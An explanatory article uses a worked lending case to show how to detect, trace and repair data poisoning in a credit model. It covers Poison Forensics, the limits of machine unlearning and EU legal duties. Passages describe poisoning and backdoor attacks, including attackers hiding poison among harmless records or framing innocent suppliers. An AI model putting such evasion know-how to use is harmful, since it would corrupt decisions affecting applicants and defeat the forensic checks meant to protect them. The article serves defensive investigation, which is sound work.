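Removing 60 random records is a weak control. It shows that losing 60 records doesn't by itself change the decision, but most random records have little to do with Marta. Removing genuine defaults by similar borrowers is a fairer comparison. If that had also led to an approval, the test would have shown only that she was close to the boundary. Correcting the false labels gives the strongest evidence because it comes closest to showing what the decision would have been with unaltered records.

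The false labels therefore caused the refusal, but someone may have entered them by mistake. The lender checks 500 random loans from the same source and finds no false labels, so the error rate there is probably below 0.6%. At that rate, about two of the 300 borrowers most like Marta would have a false label, but 47 do. If the lender had found 80 false labels among the 500 loans, a careless file conversion would have explained the 47 as well as deliberate poisoning does.

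The lender also reruns the contractor's conversion program on the original files, and the program gives the correct labels. A log shows that one account changed the 47 entries by hand on a single evening. This is strong evidence of deliberate tampering, but it doesn't identify the culprit, because someone else may have used the account.

### When the evidence stays inconclusive

Suppose instead that the two loan officers disagree, and that the models trained on the partner bank's data refuse Marta 41 times in 100. Of the 60 most influential records, 35 are defaults from the smaller lender, which destroyed most of its bank statements, and the conversion logs are missing. The lender can verify 12 of the 35 defaults and finds one false label. Correcting that label doesn't change the refusal. Removing all 60 records leads to an approval, but so does removing 60 genuine defaults by similar borrowers.

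The lender can't infer much about the other 23 records from one false label in 12, because the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. It can still test whether false labels among the 23 could explain the refusal by changing all of their labels to "repaid" and retraining the model. If the retrained model still refused Marta, they would be an unlikely explanation. In this case it approves her, so false labels among those records could have caused the refusal, but there is no evidence that they did.

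The lender should record the cause as unknown and have a senior loan officer decide the application from Marta's documents. It should also keep the evidence, since a later complaint might involve the same records.

### Tracing a known error back to a group of records

Influence scores for single records may be too unreliable for this work when the model is a neural network. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, found that even the most advanced influence functions could not reliably trace a poisoned test case to the poisoned records. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, search for the group of records responsible, rather than scoring each record alone. They start from one answer they know is wrong and discard harmless records until only the poisoned ones are left.

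1. For each training record, calculate the gradient that would push the network towards giving every possible answer the same probability. This represents having learned nothing from the record. Only the weights of the last layer count.
2. Divide the records into two groups with similar gradients.
3. For each group, fine-tune a copy of the network to give equal probabilities on that group while still fitting all the other records. The copy stands in for a network that never learned from the group.
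4. Discard the group as innocent if the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original network.
5. Divide the remaining records again, and stop when there is nothing more to discard.

If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta_{-C}$ for the weights of the copy that has unlearned group $C$, and $y_t$ for the wrong answer, the condition in step 4 is

$$\ell\big(s_{\theta_{-C}}(x_t),\,y_t\big) \le \ell\big(s_{\theta}(x_t),\,y_t\big).$$

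In bullseye polytope attacks on CIFAR-10, the network's average loss on the wrong answer was 0.61 before unlearning, 0.39 after it unlearned a clean group of training examples, and 8.81 after it unlearned a poisoned group.

Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong answers for each. The table shows four of them. Precision is the share of the identified records that were poison, and recall is the share of the poison that the method found.

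| Attack | Precision | Recall | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Bullseye polytope, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Backdoor in a malware detector | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

Influence functions had precision and recall below 69% on the first of these attacks. In one face-recognition backdoor, removing the poisons that the new method missed lowered the attack's success by only 0.08%, while removing the same number of random poisons lowered it by 1.02%.

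The method also worked well against attackers who knew about it. Shan and colleagues report that these attackers reduced precision and recall by less than 4%, but one of their tables shows a larger drop. When the attacker added 10,000 harmless records to hide the poison, precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, though the attack then succeeded only 21% of the time.

The first round of the method can also distinguish poisoning from ordinary error. If unlearning either group makes the network less confident in the wrong answer, the method finds no poisoning. In 500 ordinary errors, 100 from each of five datasets, it raised no false alarms. That result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.6%, or 6,000 people in a million, so it supports using the method to investigate complaints but not to screen everyone.

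Unlike in Marta's case, the researchers in these tests knew that each answer was wrong. Their backdoors on pictures also used 10% of the training data, compared with her attacker's 0.1%. In simple models, the method can't separate a false default from a genuine repaid loan with an identical file, because the gradient in step 1 doesn't include the record's label. For a weighted sum trained with the logistic loss, that gradient is $(p-\tfrac12)\,x$ for a record with input $x$ and predicted repayment probability $p$. A neural network can fit the false labels closely enough to change $p$ for those records, which may separate them from genuine ones.

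Class slides from Northeastern University question step 3, because the quickest way for a network to give equal probabilities on a group may be to recognise the group rather than to forget what it learned from that group. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could stage an error so that the method traces it to an innocent supplier. They recommend reliable provenance records and a human check before anyone acts on the result.

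Later work extends the idea to federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) look for the participants responsible for an error.

### Correcting the outcome and the model

Once the loan officers have approved Marta, the lender can grant her loan manually before the investigation ends, whatever caused the refusal. This is the surest remedy for her, but the model may still reject the next applicant with a similar file.

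To repair the model, the lender should correct or remove the false records and retrain from scratch. This works fully only if it has found all of them. In Marta's case it found 47 of 50, and the corrected data still lead to 18 refusals in 100 redraws, compared with 12 on clean data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports a worse outcome in experiments where 1% of the data was altered, because removing 80% of the altered records and retraining was not enough to undo the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that, with a backdoor, the new model can learn the trigger again from whatever poison is left.

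Retraining a large neural network after every complaint can be too expensive. Machine unlearning instead tries to change a finished model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in the training data, though most practical methods only approximate this. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of these methods under favourable conditions, giving each one the complete list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training.

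No method removed every kind of poison. The simplest one continues training on the clean records. Against an attack on overall accuracy, it raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% after full retraining. But it typically failed to undo targeted attacks, while the model's accuracy remained competitive. A lender that judged the repair by accuracy could conclude that it had worked even though the model still refused Marta.

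Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a more sensitive test for traces of unlearned records. They add faint random noise $\xi$ of typical size $\varepsilon$ to some training inputs and keep a copy of the noise. After unlearning, they calculate how the loss changes with each original input. If $g$ is that gradient, the test value is

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|}.$$

If the model has kept no trace of the noise, these values average zero. Most of the methods did well on a standard test of whether a model retains traces of a record, but the noise test showed that none had removed the records completely. A lender could use the noise test to check the work of a firm that sells unlearning.

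The researchers suggest two reasons for the failures. In a simple model, removing poison required a larger change to the weights than removing the same number of random clean records. The required change was also nearly at right angles to the direction in which further training on clean records moves the weights, so such training does little to undo the poison.

Some other methods have had better results, mostly against backdoors. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes a method that removed one backdoor when only 10% of the altered records were known. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes another that nearly eliminated backdoors using a small set of similarly corrupted examples, without the original training data. The 50 records in Marta's case don't share a trigger, so there may be no common pattern for such methods to remove.

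*MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the type of attack and the setting. One method kept the model accurate when it had to unlearn 2,500 false labels, but not 5,000. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning", concludes that existing methods often fail to remove poisoned behaviour. Marta's lender has no reason to risk unlearning, because it can retrain its weighted sum in seconds.

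### Legal duties and rights in the EU

If the lender operates in the European Union, its credit model is a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. Article 15 requires such systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their outputs. Where appropriate, they must include technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and test data.

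These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses whose deadline moved. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for these uses and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the amendment's official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, high-risk systems that meet the conditions of a separate EU law on the security of digital products also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

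Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including credit assessment. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

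The starting date of this right is debatable. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the amendment postponed, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) continues to apply alongside the AI Act, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or if the person explicitly consents. It must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European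 Commission proposed rewording this article, so anyone relying on it should check the current text.

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles Marta to a copy of her own data and to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. Under Article 16, she can have errors in her own data corrected. But her file was accurate, and the false records were about 47 other borrowers. Each of them has a right to have the false default corrected, while Marta has no general right to inspect their records.

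None of these provisions expressly entitles her to an investigation of the training data. An explanation could also be accurate and still leave the attack undetected. If the lender told her that the model refused her because her debts were too high for her income, that might be how the poisoned model reached its answer. Her right to contest the decision and have a person review it is more useful, because a loan officer can approve her without knowing why the model refused.
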